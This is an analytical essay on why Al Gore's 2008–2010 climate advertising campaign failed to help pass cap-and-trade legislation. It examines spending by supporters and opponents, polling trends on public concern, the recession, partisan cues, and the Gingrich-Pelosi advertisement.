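It is unknown how much of this money was a response to Gore's announcement. The coalition was already spending heavily in 2008, and its members had plenty of reason to fight a bill that came closer to passing than any before it. But the account does show that if a campaign announces a large budget before raising it, opponents can act on the figure whether or not the money arrives.

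The coal coalition also shows why lobbying figures can mislead. It told Congress that it spent $9.9 million on lobbying in 2008, but its tax return showed nearly $40 million for advertising, grassroots work and other efforts to get its message across. *Last year, clean-coal group spent almost $40 million on lobbying, broadly defined* (2009), a blog summary of a report by the news service Greenwire, explains that Congress lets organisations choose between several ways of counting, and the coalition chose one that leaves out advertising, grassroots organising, and state and local lobbying.

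### Did environmental groups really spend more?

Nisbet's most surprising finding is that environmental groups outspent their opponents on climate and energy in 2009, by $394 million to $259 million. He describes the figures as only approximate. Few of the opponents say how much they spend on each issue, so he read their annual reports, tax filings and websites and assigned each a percentage of its total programme spending:

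- **10 percent** for most conservative think tanks and advocacy groups, such as the Heritage Foundation and Americans for Prosperity.
- **25 percent** for the Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and the American Farm Bureau.
- **50 percent** for the American Petroleum Institute and the National Mining Association.
- **80 percent** for four think tanks known largely for their work on climate change, including the Heartland Institute.
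- **100 percent** for the coal coalition, the Institute for Energy Research and the institute's advocacy arm.

The opponents' total depends mostly on two of these judgements. Counting half of the Petroleum Institute's spending adds $97 million and counting a quarter of the Chamber's adds $53 million, which together make up 58 percent of the total. The Chamber's share is low because news reports said that 40 percent of its 2009 budget went to health care, and health insurers had given it $86 million to fight health care reform.

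But a quarter is still a guess. If the true shares were three quarters for the Petroleum Institute and half for the Chamber, the opponents' total would be about $361 million. If they were a quarter and a tenth, it would be about $180 million. (One entry also seems to be a slip. The tables count all $3.9 million spent by the Independent Women's Forum, a conservative group, as climate and energy spending, although the stated rule would count a tenth.)

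Environmental groups more often published a figure. The Environmental Defense Fund reported spending $33.3 million on "stabilizing climate." But the $394 million total includes much spending that had little to do with passing a bill. About $78 million is a tenth of what large conservation organisations spent, including the World Wildlife Fund, which works in many countries. Another $34 million is spending by ClimateWorks and the Greentech Action Fund, which finance other organisations, so the total may count some money twice. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, which did not support cap and trade, account for $10 million.

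Taking all of that out leaves about $273 million for environmentalists, still slightly more than the $259 million for their opponents. The claim that environmentalists spent 50% more is therefore weak, because it depends on counting one side's spending generously and on uncertain percentages for the other. The evidence better supports the claim that the two sides spent similar amounts.

Both totals also leave out the companies' own spending. ExxonMobil alone spent $29 million on advertising in the first ten months of 2010, according to an advertising research firm's analysis for the Alliance. Much of the oil companies' advertising promoted the companies without mentioning the bill, but it could still make government action seem less necessary. On the other side, the total excludes the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that supported the bill and spent tens of millions of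 dollars across all its issues.

Other sources give a much lower figure for the environmentalists. Guber (2020), in *High Hopes and Bitter Disappointment*, cites estimates of nearly $100 million for their effort to pass cap and trade. An unnamed Obama administration official also said $100 million when he complained that the groups "weren't able to get a single Republican convert." Both figures seem to cover only the campaign for the bill, so they can be consistent with the $394 million. Guber's narrower measure is more relevant here, but it has no equivalent for opponents.

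Applying each organisation's percentage to its advertising, where the opponents' lead looked largest, reduces the opponents' $167 million to about $79 million, still well above the $47.7 million for the Alliance and its allies. If the Alliance had spent $60 million on advertisements that year instead of $34 million, its side would have reached about $74 million. Most of the gap therefore comes from money that Gore's campaign had planned to spend and did not.

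### Lobbying money and legal limits

The claim that opponents had a legal advantage is better supported than the claim about total spending, but Nisbet reports the size of the advantage inconsistently. In one place he says that 85 percent of the opponents' climate and energy spending was free of lobbying limits, and in two others he says about two-thirds. His tables support 85 percent, with trade associations accounting for 84 percent and 501(c)(4) groups for another 1 percent. The lower figure seems to come from the opponents' spending on all issues, including health care and taxes, 66 percent of which was by trade associations.

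Environmental groups had partly got around their own limits by working with companies. The corporate members of USCAP spent $153 million on lobbying in 2009, and other companies and organisations that supported cap and trade spent $64 million. Adding the environmental groups' $13 million brings the total to about $229 million, compared with $272 million for prominent opponents. The comparison at the start of this section, $419 million against $22 million, is misleading because it counts the whole energy industry as opponents. Shell and BP belonged to USCAP, and many natural gas companies wanted to change the bill in their favour, not stop it.

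But the smaller gap is not much more reliable. Companies had to disclose which bills they lobbied on, not how much they spent on each, so General Electric's $26 million covers all its federal lobbying that year. The Chamber's $144 million makes up more than half of the opponents' total and includes advertising, whereas the coal coalition is counted at only $1.6 million. Nisbet therefore treats the totals as a measure of each side's capacity.

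Corporate allies were also less committed than environmental ones. Skocpol points out that a company could bargain for favourable terms inside USCAP while belonging to a trade association that lobbied against the result. Four companies, including BP and ConocoPhillips, left USCAP in February 2010, when the Senate had not yet voted. They had provided a quarter of its members' lobbying money.

### Would more money have passed the bill?

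Even if the two sides spent about the same amount, both may have spent too little to change many minds. John Murry, a marketing professor at the University of Iowa, said when the campaign began that its media budget should be ten times larger. He noted that Coca-Cola and Pepsi each spent more than a billion dollars a year just to get people to prefer their soft drinks. But a soft drink company has to win over millions of customers repeatedly, while the climate bill needed a limited number of additional votes in one chamber. Murry's comparison is most relevant if those votes could be won only by changing national opinion first.

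Research on lobbying gives some reason to doubt that money usually decides such fights. Nisbet cites *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), in which the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues studied nearly 100 policy issues and found that the coalition with fewer resources was no more likely to lose. Spending could still matter, because if each side raises more when the other does, much of the effect may cancel out, as may have happened with the Alliance and the coal coalition. An average over many issues also doesn't show what happened to this bill.

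Campaign donations in this case fit the finding, because the bill's supporters gave more than its opponents but could not get the Senate to vote on it. In the two years before the House vote, interest groups that supported the bill gave House members $35 million, and those that opposed it gave $4 million. In the two years before the Senate gave up, supporting groups gave senators $6.4 million and opposing groups gave $1.2 million. These donors had many other interests in Congress, so few of the gifts can have been payment for a vote on climate.

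The result was different in California the same year, where oil companies backed Proposition 23, a ballot measure to suspend the state's climate law. The measure's supporters raised about $10.6 million. Its opponents raised at least $25 million, more than half of it from very rich donors, and defeated it by 61 percent to 39. So donors could still outspend the oil industry when they wanted to. But the opponents were defending an existing law and needed only a majority of voters. They also recruited 3,200 volunteers and contacted hundreds of thousands of voters in the last three days.

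The health care campaign is a closer comparison, because it had to get a bill through the same Senate. Skocpol puts the budget of HCAN, the coalition that organised local pressure for the law, at $47 million over two years. The Alliance and its Action Fund spent $115 million in 2008 and 2009, nearly two and a half times as much, so it is hard to believe that the Alliance failed simply because it spent too little. But HCAN also had other allies and a president who put health care first, so its smaller budget alone doesn't prove that its methods were better.

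## Did the advertising move public opinion?

Americans became less worried about global warming during the two years the Alliance spent its $115 million. The polling firm Gallup asks every March, "How much do you personally worry about global warming?" In 2008, a few weeks before the first advertisement, 66 percent worried a great deal or a fair amount, according to Gallup's *In U.S., Concerns About Global Warming Stable at Lower Levels* (2011). The figure dropped to 60 percent in 2009 and 52 percent in 2010, as the news report *Fewer Americans worry about climate change* (2011) noted. If the advertising was meant to make people care more, the campaign seems to have failed at an early step of Gore's theory, before any senator had to vote.

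Concern about climate change might have fallen even further without the campaign, because the economy collapsed in the same period. The polls can't rule this out, but they show which opinions fell, when, and among whom, which makes some explanations of the fall more plausible than others.

### Belief fell most among the people the campaign needed

The other long series of polls is about belief. The Pew Research Center asked people whether, from what they had read and heard, there was "solid evidence that the average temperature on earth has been getting warmer." The share who said yes fell from 71 percent in *A Deeper Partisan Divide Over Global Warming* (2008) to 57 percent eighteen months later in *Fewer Americans See Solid Evidence of Global Warming* (2009).

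Pew conducted the first of these polls by phone from 23 to 27 April 2008. The Alliance had then been on the air for three weeks and was running the Pelosi-Gingrich advertisement, so the poll is not quite a "before" measurement. Gallup's March poll is a cleaner baseline.

The table shows the percentage of adults who gave each answer. The later Pew figures come from Pew Research Center (2012) and the trade magazine ISHN (2011), which reported on Pew's survey that year.

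| Answer | Pollster | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry a great deal or a fair amount | Gallup | 66 | 60 | 52 | 51 |
| Global warming is a very serious problem | Pew Research Center | 44 | 35 | 32 | 38 |
| The earth is warming, mostly because of human activity | Pew Research Center | 47 | 36 | 34 | 38 |

Any single poll may be unreliable. The share of Americans who saw solid evidence of warming rose from 70 to 79 percent between June and July 2006, and it is hard to believe that about a tenth of Americans changed their minds in a month. But the fall after 2008 was larger and appears in several questions from two separate pollsters.

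The decline was also very uneven. Pew Research Center found that between April 2008 and October 2009, the share who saw solid evidence of global warming fell from 83 to 75 percent among Democrats, from 75 to 53 percent among independents, and from 49 to 35 percent among Republicans. Moderate and liberal Republicans had the steepest drop of any political group, from 69 to 41 percent. These were the people the couch advertisements should have suited best, since they were not committed activists and might have listened to Newt Gingrich. The drop was even larger in one region, the Mountain West, where the share fell from 75 to 44 percent.

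Gallup found a somewhat different pattern when it asked whether the effects of global warming had already begun. The share who said they had fell by similar amounts among Democrats, independents and Republicans, but it fell a great deal among conservatives and hardly changed among liberals. Both results can be right, because many Democrats at the time were moderates or conservatives. Pew Research Center also found a gap within the party in 2009, when 70 percent of liberal Democrats called global warming a very serious problem, compared with 39 percent of other Democrats.

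### Half the country supported a limit and few had heard of the bill

Belief in warming and support for a law to limit it are separate opinions. In October 2009, three months after the House vote, 50 percent of Americans still favoured the bill's basic idea of limiting carbon emissions and making companies pay for them, even if energy prices rose, and 39 percent opposed it. Among those who saw no solid evidence of warming, 31 percent wanted the limits anyway, perhaps because they disliked pollution or imported oil.

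This means that a large fall in belief need not cause an equally large fall in support. Suppose that the only thing that changed between the two Pew surveys was how many people held each view about warming, and that people with a given view were as likely to favour limits in 2008 as in 2009. Then support would have been about 55 percent in April 2008. A drop of 14 points in belief would have cost the bill only about 5 points of support. (This is a rough calculation, since people can also change their minds about a law without changing their minds about the science.)

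Support was also lowest in the regions where the bill most needed it. It was 46 percent in the South, 44 percent in the Midwest and 42 percent in the Mountain West, compared with 62 percent near the Pacific coast and 56 percent in the Northeast.

A more damaging result for the Alliance is that 55 percent of people in the same survey said they had heard nothing at all about the "cap and trade" policy that the president and Congress were considering. Another 30 percent had heard a little and 14 percent a lot. In a separate quiz that month, only 23 percent could identify energy and the environment as the subject of cap and trade. Most of the rest were unsure, while 29 percent thought it had to do with health care, banking reform or unemployment.

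People who had heard a lot about cap and trade opposed limits on emissions by 64 percent to 32. Twenty-eight percent of conservative Republicans had heard a lot about it, compared with 8 percent of Democrats. Opponents' advertising may have persuaded some of them, or people who already disliked the idea may have followed the news about it more closely. In either case, a senator who heard from well-informed constituents that autumn would mostly have heard from opponents.

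A smaller share of Democrats than Republicans had heard of the Democratic bill, and the campaign's choice of message is a more likely cause than the recession or the health care debate. For its first year, the Alliance told viewers that it was not promoting any particular bill, and even in the summer of 2009 its volunteers talked on doorsteps mainly about clean energy jobs. A recession can make people care less about the climate, but it doesn't obviously explain the gap between the parties. Pew Research Center pointed out that the health care debate took up much of the public's attention, but this was true of both parties.

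### The issue stayed at the bottom of the list

The fairest test is how high a priority people gave global warming, because Gore started the campaign knowing that people agreed with him but ranked the issue low. Every January, Pew read people a list of about twenty issues and asked whether each should be a top priority for the president and Congress. The share who called global warming a top priority fell from 38 percent in 2007 to 35 percent in 2008 and 30 percent in 2009. The issue ranked last in both 2008 and 2009.

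By the January 2009 survey, nine months after the launch, the Alliance had spent $66.8 million. The share of Democrats who called global warming a top priority had barely changed, at 45 percent compared with 47 percent a year earlier, and the issue ranked sixteenth of twenty. Among independents, the share had dropped from 38 to 25 percent. Cathy Zoi had wanted 70 percent of the public to make climate one of their top three voting issues. The survey used a much easier standard, since people could call every issue on the list a top priority, and fewer than half of Democrats said it of global warming.

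Time's reviewer liked the advertisements and noted during the 2008 election that they had been seen very widely. But neither candidate was talking much about climate change, and high petrol prices had made voters receptive to John McCain's call for more offshore drilling. The supervisors of Santa Barbara County, California, had just voted 3 to 2 in favour of drilling off their coast. The reviewer suggested that those three votes were more pertinent than the campaign's sign-ups, which had passed 1.5 million.

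The sign-ups show that the campaign reached people. They are weak evidence of whether it changed anyone's mind, because those who already agreed with Gore were the most likely to give him an email address.

If pollsters had asked again in 2010 whether people thought the problem had a solution, the answers would have been a better guide to the advertising than another poll on whether the earth was warming, because the question was closer to the campaign's message. In April 2008, 74 percent of those who saw evidence of warming said it was possible to reduce its effects, up from 67 percent in June 2006. The 74 percent comes to only about 53 percent of all adults. Of those who saw evidence, 47 percent thought that reducing the effects would take major sacrifices, while 23 percent thought technology could do it without them. With its ads showing wind turbines and solar plants, the Alliance was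 arguing for the minority view.

### The case for blaming the recession

The usual explanation for the fall is economic. When people fear for their jobs, they want the government to deal with the economy first, and a law that raises energy prices seems like a luxury. *Economic Conditions and Public Opinion on Climate Change*, a review of research, also describes motivated reasoning. People who want the government to concentrate on the economy feel some tension if they also think the climate is in danger, and they can reduce that tension by deciding the danger is smaller than they had thought. This would explain why a recession could change answers to a factual question about temperature.

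The review reports that public concern about the environment has followed the business cycle since the 1970s. A person's own income or employment has much less effect, at least in developed countries. People seem to respond to the general state of the economy, even when they keep their jobs. This is consistent with the Pew data, in which adults under 30 were the only age group whose share calling global warming a very serious problem did not fall, although young workers have especially high unemployment in a recession.

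If the recession caused the fall in concern, concern should have returned as the economy improved, and to some extent it did. The share who saw solid evidence of warming rose from 57 percent in 2009 to 63 percent in 2011, according to ISHN. The share who blamed human activity rose from 34 percent in 2010 to 42 percent in 2012. Worry in Gallup's polls had not recovered at all by March 2011, but this is only weak evidence against the recession explanation because unemployment was still very high.

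A bigger difficulty for the economic explanation is that the decline started months before the financial crisis. Between January 2007 and April 2008, the share of Republicans who saw solid evidence of warming fell from 62 to 49 percent, while the shares of Democrats and independents hardly changed. The economy was weakening by the end of that period, but it is unclear why that would have affected only Republicans. The most intense concern also peaked before the campaign. Drexel University's *Study Predicts Public Opinion on Climate Change* reports that the share who worried "a great deal" fell from 41 percent in 2007 to 28 percent in 2010. Gallup (2009) put it at 34 percent in between.

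The recession probably explains a good part of the fall after 2008, but Republicans had already begun to turn against the idea for some other reason.

### The case for blaming politics and the news

*Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012), the best-known study of the question, ranks politics as the most important influence on public concern. It combined 74 surveys from January 2002 to December 2010 into a single quarterly measure of that concern.

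Polls are hard to combine because pollsters ask different questions. If 66 percent "worry" in one poll and 44 percent call the problem "very serious" in another, the difference doesn't show whether concern fell. The sociologists used political scientist James Stimson's method, which relies on changes in the answers to the same question. If worry falls by 6 points and "very serious" falls by 9 over the same year, both suggest a decline, and the method estimates the trend they share. With enough overlapping questions, it produces a continuous line even though no single question appears in every quarter.

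Brulle and colleagues then compared this line with five possible influences: extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, media advocacy and cues from political leaders. Extreme weather had no effect on national opinion, and giving the public scientific information had a minimal effect. They concluded that mobilisation by political leaders and advocacy groups was critical in shaping opinion.

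The Solving for Pattern blog post *Robert Brulle* (2013) quotes an interview in which Brulle said that news coverage of climate change had peaked in 2007 and 2008 and had since fallen to about its 2002 level. Public concern rose and fell with it. If coverage drives concern, the Alliance was buying airtime just as free coverage of its issue was declining, and its $100 million a year would have had to make up for that loss before it could raise concern.

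But news editors also respond to what audiences want to read, and politicians respond to polls. When concern, coverage and political attention all fall together, it is hard to tell which decline caused the others. The study also covers only 36 quarters, too few to easily separate influences that moved at the same time.

Other polls are consistent with the finding about information. The share of Americans who said they understood global warming very or fairly well rose from 74 percent in 2006 to 80 percent in 2011, according to Gallup, even as they worried about it less. Democrats and Republicans with college degrees were also further apart than those without. In April 2008, 75 percent of Democrats with a college degree said that humans were warming the planet, compared with 52 percent of other Democrats. Among Republicans, 19 percent of graduates said so, compared with 31 percent of the rest.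 People may draw different conclusions from the same information depending on which politicians they trust, which is one reason the choice of messengers was so important.

In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, an association of academics, Brulle and Jenkins wrote that a communication strategy "focused only on education" was unlikely to raise concern, and that campaigns had to be part of a broader political strategy. This is a fair criticism of much environmental communication, but it fits the Alliance only partly. Its advertisements contained very little science, and from the beginning they asked people to demand action from their leaders. In 2009 the Alliance added organisers and backed a specific bill, which is close to what the brief recommends, but concern continued to fall. The study counts advocacy as one of the main influences on opinion, so someone could even cite it in the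 campaign's favour.

The economic and political explanations may also overlap. A financial crisis pushes the climate out of the news and gives politicians a reason to call a climate bill a threat to jobs. If the crisis affected opinion mainly in this way, researchers who point to media coverage and political leaders could be describing the same events as researchers who point to the economy.

### Other suspects

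Gallup's *Americans' Global Warming Concerns Continue to Drop* (2010) mentions two more possible causes. In the autumn of 2009, news organisations began reporting allegations that climate scientists had made errors and doctored data. That winter also brought record snow and cold to parts of the country. By March 2010, only about half of Americans said most scientists believed global warming was happening, down 13 points from two years earlier. The share who thought the seriousness of global warming was generally exaggerated reached 48 percent, the highest since Gallup first asked in 1997.

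These events may explain some of the later decline, but it began before them. Pew finished its second survey on 4 October 2009, before the scandal and the snow, and belief had already fallen by 14 points. The share who thought the problem was exaggerated was already 41 percent by March 2009. However, the share who expected global warming to pose a serious threat in their own lifetime fell mostly in the second year, from 40 percent in 2008 to 38 percent in 2009 and 32 percent in 2010.

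Gallup later raised the possibility that people worry less about the environment when a Democrat is president, because they assume the president is dealing with it. The timing roughly fits, since Obama took office in January 2009. But belief in warming recovered in 2011 and 2012, while he was still president. If the theory were right, Democrats would also have relaxed the most, because they trusted Obama most, but in the Pew surveys they changed the least.

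Gallup also noted that its measures had mostly risen until 2008, during the years when Gore published his book, released his film and won the Nobel Prize. The economy was better in those years and there was far more news coverage, so the earlier rise doesn't show that the free publicity worked and the paid advertising did not. As with all the other comparisons, too many other conditions differed between the two periods.

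### Why nobody can separate out the campaign's effect

Pew reported that belief in warming fell from 71 to 57 percent, but this doesn't show whether the advertising worked, because we don't know how far belief would have fallen without it. If the recession, the politicians and the news would together have lowered belief by 14 points had the Alliance never existed, the advertising had no effect. If they would have lowered it by 18 points, the advertising prevented a further 4-point fall, which would be an impressive result. If they would have lowered it by 11, the advertising lowered belief by another 3, perhaps by annoying people who disliked Gore.

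Any change in national opinion after the spring of 2008 could have come from the Alliance's advertisements or from the financial crisis, which arrived within six months of the launch. Separating the two effects would require knowing how opinion changed among similar people who did not see the campaign. The Alliance bought national airtime, so no region went without the advertisements, and the crisis also affected the whole country.

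A more elaborate statistical study would not isolate the campaign's effect. Someone could add the campaign to a model like the one Brulle and colleagues used, but the new variable would only mark the last 11 of the 36 quarters. The crisis, the new president and most of the decline in news coverage fall in those same quarters.

The campaign's second year allows a comparison between places, because the Alliance hired organisers in only 28 states and aimed some advertisements at particular House districts. But a simple comparison could mislead, because the Alliance chose places whose representatives were undecided, and many were in industrial regions that the recession hit hard. Belief in warming fell from 69 to 49 percent around the Great Lakes, a much larger drop than in the country as a whole. The Alliance might therefore appear to have turned people against its cause, when it had gone where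 opinion was already worsening.

The polls were also too small to detect an effect that a donor might reasonably have hoped for. Each Pew survey had about 1,500 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points, so the margin on the difference between two surveys was about 4 points. The United States had roughly 230 million adults, so one percentage point was 2.3 million people. If the Alliance's $115 million had persuaded that many, it would have paid $50 per person. Some donors would have been happy with that price, but an ordinary national poll could not have detected a change that small.

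The Alliance may have commissioned tracking polls, as large advertisers usually do. These could show whether people remembered and liked the advertisements. But without a comparison group that had not seen them, even a very good tracking poll could not have separated the effect of the campaign from the effect of the crisis.

The Alliance could have settled the question with a holdout group, by choosing some cities at random and not advertising there for the first few months. To do this, it could have bought time from local stations and cable systems instead of national networks, although local time usually costs more per viewer. The recession would have hit both sets of cities, so a difference between them would have been due to the advertising. To have a good chance of detecting an effect of 2 percentage points, researchers would have needed to interview at least 9,800 people or so in each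 group, and somewhat more to account for people in the same city tending to resemble each other. They would also have had to ask how important people considered climate change and whether they supported the bill, because a lack of public belief in warming was never the obstacle to passing a law.

Before it bought its first airtime, the Alliance had to decide whether to have a comparison group. The Martin Agency bought the national slots in February 2008, which ruled out a comparison group for the opening months, before the economy overwhelmed other influences on public opinion.

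## Did bipartisan messages and Gore's leadership help or hurt?

The Alliance tried hard to keep climate change from looking like a Democratic cause. It paired Newt Gingrich with Nancy Pelosi and Pat Robertson with Al Sharpton, hoping that conservatives would listen to conservatives. Belief in global warming then fell fastest among moderate and liberal Republicans, and some researchers think Gore himself helped turn Republicans away.

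Both the hope and the criticism depend on party cues, the signals from politicians from which supporters learn what people like them think. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021), an overview of the research, explains that voters use these cues as shortcuts, especially on a subject like climate, where few can judge the science. A Republican who knew little about carbon emissions but had admired Gingrich since the 1990s could learn from the couch advertisement that wanting climate action was an acceptable Republican opinion.

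### Why put opponents on the same couch

At the launch, Lobe (2008) reported in *Major Climate Campaign Hits U.S. Airwaves* that the pairs were also meant to suggest that the threat was serious enough to unite people who disagreed about nearly everything else. Viewers could learn more from Gingrich's support than from Pelosi's, because they expected her to favour environmental laws, while he usually opposed what she supported.

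Some experimental evidence supports this idea. *Consensus is a Cue for Quality* (2024), a working paper based on survey experiments, examines how voters react when the other party unexpectedly supports their own party's proposal. The results favoured the theory that voters decide the proposal must be good over the theory that they suspect their side has given away too much. In 2009, however, the equivalent would be Democrats hearing that Republicans liked Waxman-Markey. It is less clear that Republicans would follow Gingrich towards a Democratic position.

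The Alliance also planned to pair the Dixie Chicks, who had angered many country music fans by denouncing the Iraq war, with Toby Keith, a patriotic country star. Organisers defended the strategy by citing two famous public service advertisements, against littering and drug use. Those are not very close precedents, because littering was not a partisan issue.

Early 2008 was nevertheless a reasonable time to try a bipartisan campaign. McCain, by then the presumptive Republican nominee, wanted to cut emissions to 60 percent below 1990 levels by 2050, while Obama and Hillary Clinton favoured cuts of up to 80 percent. The likely leaders of both parties therefore agreed that emissions should be cut, though they disagreed about how much. Lobe also reported that Gore had had particular success with evangelical leaders, traditionally among the groups most resistant to environmental activism, so Robertson's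 appearance reflected some wider support among them.

One warning sign had already appeared, however, in the 2008 Republican primaries. Mitt Romney, a former governor of Massachusetts, had once seemed open to cap and trade but turned against it during that campaign, according to Skocpol. He evidently thought the party's voters would prefer that. Those voters chose McCain anyway, so the Alliance could reasonably have read the primaries as good news.

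### What Gingrich did next

Soon after the couch advertisement, Gingrich launched a well-funded "Drill now!" campaign for more oil drilling. In August 2008 a post on the liberal blog Daily Kos called the advertisement "especially galling" because of this timing. A politician can consistently want more oil now and cleaner energy later, and in the advertisement Gingrich had talked about innovation, not about using less energy. But petrol prices were very high that summer, and Republicans who took their cues from him would have had trouble telling that he also considered climate change urgent.

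In April 2009 Newt Gingrich testified against Waxman-Markey at a House hearing where Gore testified for it. The "We" advertisement Gingrich had appeared in did not mention cap and trade, so he could oppose the bill without contradicting anything he had said in it. The vague script had probably also made it easier for him to take part in the first place.

Gingrich disowned the advertisement when he ran for president. By December 2011, when he was tied for the lead in the Republican race, he had told Fox News that making it was "probably the dumbest single thing I've ever done." That month, a group supporting Romney attacked him in a television commercial in Iowa and Florida. The commercial listed an ethics fine, money from the mortgage company Freddie Mac and his views on immigration, and added that he had "teamed with Nancy Pelosi and Al Gore on global warming." Moorhead (2011), in *Attack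 ad says Newt Gingrich aligned with Dems on global warming*, rated that claim true for PolitiFact.

His campaign also said he opposed cap and trade, although PolitiFact found he had supported it. Gore responded, "I'm grateful that he did it, and I'm sorry that he's changed his position."

The attack relied on the names of two Democrats, including Gore, who had not appeared on the couch, and did not explain what was wrong with Gingrich's view of the climate. Romney's record was similar to Gingrich's, but in the race for the 2012 nomination he began to question whether humans contributed to global warming. The Alliance had wanted to show Republicans that one of their leaders could support action safely, but three and a half years later the same footage helped to show them the political danger of doing so.

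None of this could have affected the Senate in 2010, because the attack came more than a year later. But it suggests that Republicans who withdrew their support earlier had judged their party correctly.

### One advertisement against a party's other messages

The simplest criticism of the couch advertisement is that one friendly commercial could not outweigh everything else Republicans heard from their party. If the count of about 300 airings is right, each of the three cable news channels showed it about seven times a day for roughly two weeks. A regular viewer might have seen it several times. Gingrich and other Republican politicians kept talking about energy for two more years afterward, before the Senate gave up.

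Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, gives a reason to think that continuing political messages matter. He compared conservatives' doubts about climate change with their doubts about evolution, another subject on which scientists agree. News consumption was perhaps the strongest predictor of whether conservatives doubted climate change, but it had no influence on their views on evolution. If general distrust of science were the cause, news consumption should have mattered about equally for both. The difference suggests that conservatives learned their doubts about climate change from political debate.

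But the criticism fits 2009 and 2010 better than the spring of 2008. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula write in the Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization* that under 20 percent of Republican messages in the news cast doubt on climate science while George W. Bush was president. Such messages became much more common under Obama, after the Tea Party emerged, and their share exceeded 40 percent in his second term. Republican voters were getting mixed signals from their leaders when the couch advertisement ran. Yet the share of Republicans who saw solid evidence of warming had already dropped 13 points since January 2007.

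### Gore as a signal to Republicans

Merkley and Stecula think Republicans were reacting to Democrats. People follow politicians they like, but they may also move away from a position when politicians they dislike adopt it. On this view, a Democrat who calls for climate action can make Republicans more sceptical, even if no Republican leader says anything.

For *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism for each quarter from 2001 to 2014, and used automated analysis of news stories to measure how often each party's politicians appeared in climate coverage. Scepticism among Republicans rose and fell with the number of Democratic messages, and the changes in messages seemed to come first. In a later experiment with 3,000 Americans, Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science reported more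 sceptical views.

Their account of the coverage makes the theory more plausible. At times, more than half of climate stories mentioned Democratic leaders, and since the 1990s between 90 and 100 percent of those leaders' messages had supported the science or some policy to limit warming. Republican leaders appeared less and less often after 2001, eventually in under 10 percent of coverage. Republicans who followed the news therefore heard about climate change mostly from Democrats.

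They heard from Gore in particular. In 2007 he featured in nearly a quarter of network television stories about climate change, almost one in five newspaper stories, and more than half of the stories on Fox News. Around the time his film came out in 2006, 75 percent of Republicans viewed him unfavourably. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who later campaigned for climate action, told the Christian Science Monitor (*GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change*) that when he first arrived in Congress he knew nothing about the subject except that Gore was for action, "and that was the end of the inquiry for me."

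The early decline in Republican belief fits this explanation quite well, because it came when Gore was most prominent. But most of that decline came before the We campaign's first advertisement, so it is evidence about the effect of Gore's fame, not the effect of the Alliance's spending.

The research also leaves room for other causes. Democrats talk most about the climate when they are trying to pass a law or sign a treaty, and Republicans may object to the cost of the law rather than to the person proposing it. A study of quarterly averages can't separate these two reactions. The experiment avoids that problem because the researchers controlled who saw the Democratic message. However, they recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so the sample was not representative. They also published the experiment twelve years after the campaign's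 launch, when the parties were further apart and Republicans may have become quicker to reject anything a Democrat said.

More recent research raises doubts about how strong party cues are in ordinary news. According to PoliSciData's *Real News, Weak Party Cues*, a 2025 study by the political scientist Rasmus Skytte found that most people barely changed their policy views. *Do Party Cues Matter in Real-World News?*, a conference abstract that seems to describe the same experiment, says the researchers made two versions of each of 80 Associated Press articles about policy proposals, one with the party cues and one without, and showed them to 8,000 Americans. Artificial experiments may exaggerate the effect of cues by making them impossible to miss. But reading one article is very different from hearing Gore discuss the climate for years, and small effects could add up.

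Merkley and Stecula also reject the best-known rival explanation, that conservative think tanks and fossil fuel companies misled the public. They found that people who denied climate change appeared in no more than 25 percent of articles on the subject between 1984 and 2014. But a quarter of the coverage would still be a lot, and they acknowledge that Fox News was much more likely than other outlets to carry messages disputing the science. The think tanks and companies may also have influenced Republican politicians, whose views then reached voters.

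Gore can't fully explain the partisan divide over climate change. According to Gallup figures in the essay, the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who worried a great deal about climate change grew from 14 percentage points in 2000 to 49 in 2017, and much of that growth came after the Alliance had stopped advertising.

It is also hard to say whether a different founder would have helped the Alliance. Gore brought it publicity, donors and the two former rivals on the couch. A less divisive person might have offended fewer Republicans but raised much less money. The Alliance sensibly kept him out of most of its advertisements, but it could not stop opponents from mentioning him.

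Gore's theory had a deeper problem, according to the essay. When an issue becomes more important to the public, politicians take sides on it, and their supporters follow. Gore needed people to care more about the climate without splitting by party, but getting them to care more makes a split harder to avoid. A campaign led by scientists or generals might have delayed the split, but it would have been difficult to keep politicians out of a campaign meant to pass a law.

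### Did Gore stand to profit?

Opponents also attacked Gore's motives, saying he was promoting a law that would make him rich. He was a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, which invested in clean energy companies, and had co-founded the investment firm Generation Investment Management. A cap on carbon would make coal and oil more expensive, so companies that sold the alternatives would become more valuable.

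Gore answered that he was giving the money away. HuffPost, citing his interview with the Washington Post at the launch, listed what he had devoted to the campaign: his proceeds from *An Inconvenient Truth* and its companion book, his Kleiner Perkins salary, and several prizes, including his share of the Nobel Peace Prize. He also promised the earnings from his next book. When Representative Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, raised the charge at the April 2009 hearing, he said he had put every penny he made from such investments into the Alliance.

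This is a good answer to the claim that greed made Gore an environmentalist, since he had published a book on the environment in 1992, long before he had any of these investments. It is a less complete answer about conflicts of interest, because a partner in an investment firm may receive a share of its profits years later, and giving away a salary doesn't settle what happens to that money. Gore also declined to say how much he had given in total, which made his donations hard for outsiders to check. HuffPost mentioned more than $2.7 million, but it is unclear from its wording whether this covered all the sources or only the prizes.

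The charge probably created little Republican hostility toward Gore, because three quarters of Republicans already disliked him in 2006, before he joined Kleiner Perkins. It could have given them another reason to ignore him, and it may have worried some independents. No survey seems to have measured its effect.

### Would conservatives have done better on their own?

If Gore and Pelosi put Republicans off, the obvious alternative was to have conservatives speak without them. Merkley and Stecula cite 2018 research by Lyle Scruggs and others in which Republicans became less likely to deny climate change after hearing Republican politicians endorse the science. They also cite an experiment featuring Mark Lynas, a writer who gave up his opposition to genetically modified crops. People who read his old argument followed by his new one became more favourable to the crops than people who read only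 the scientific case. Because converts can be persuasive, it was more damaging for the Alliance that its most famous Republican later turned against its message.

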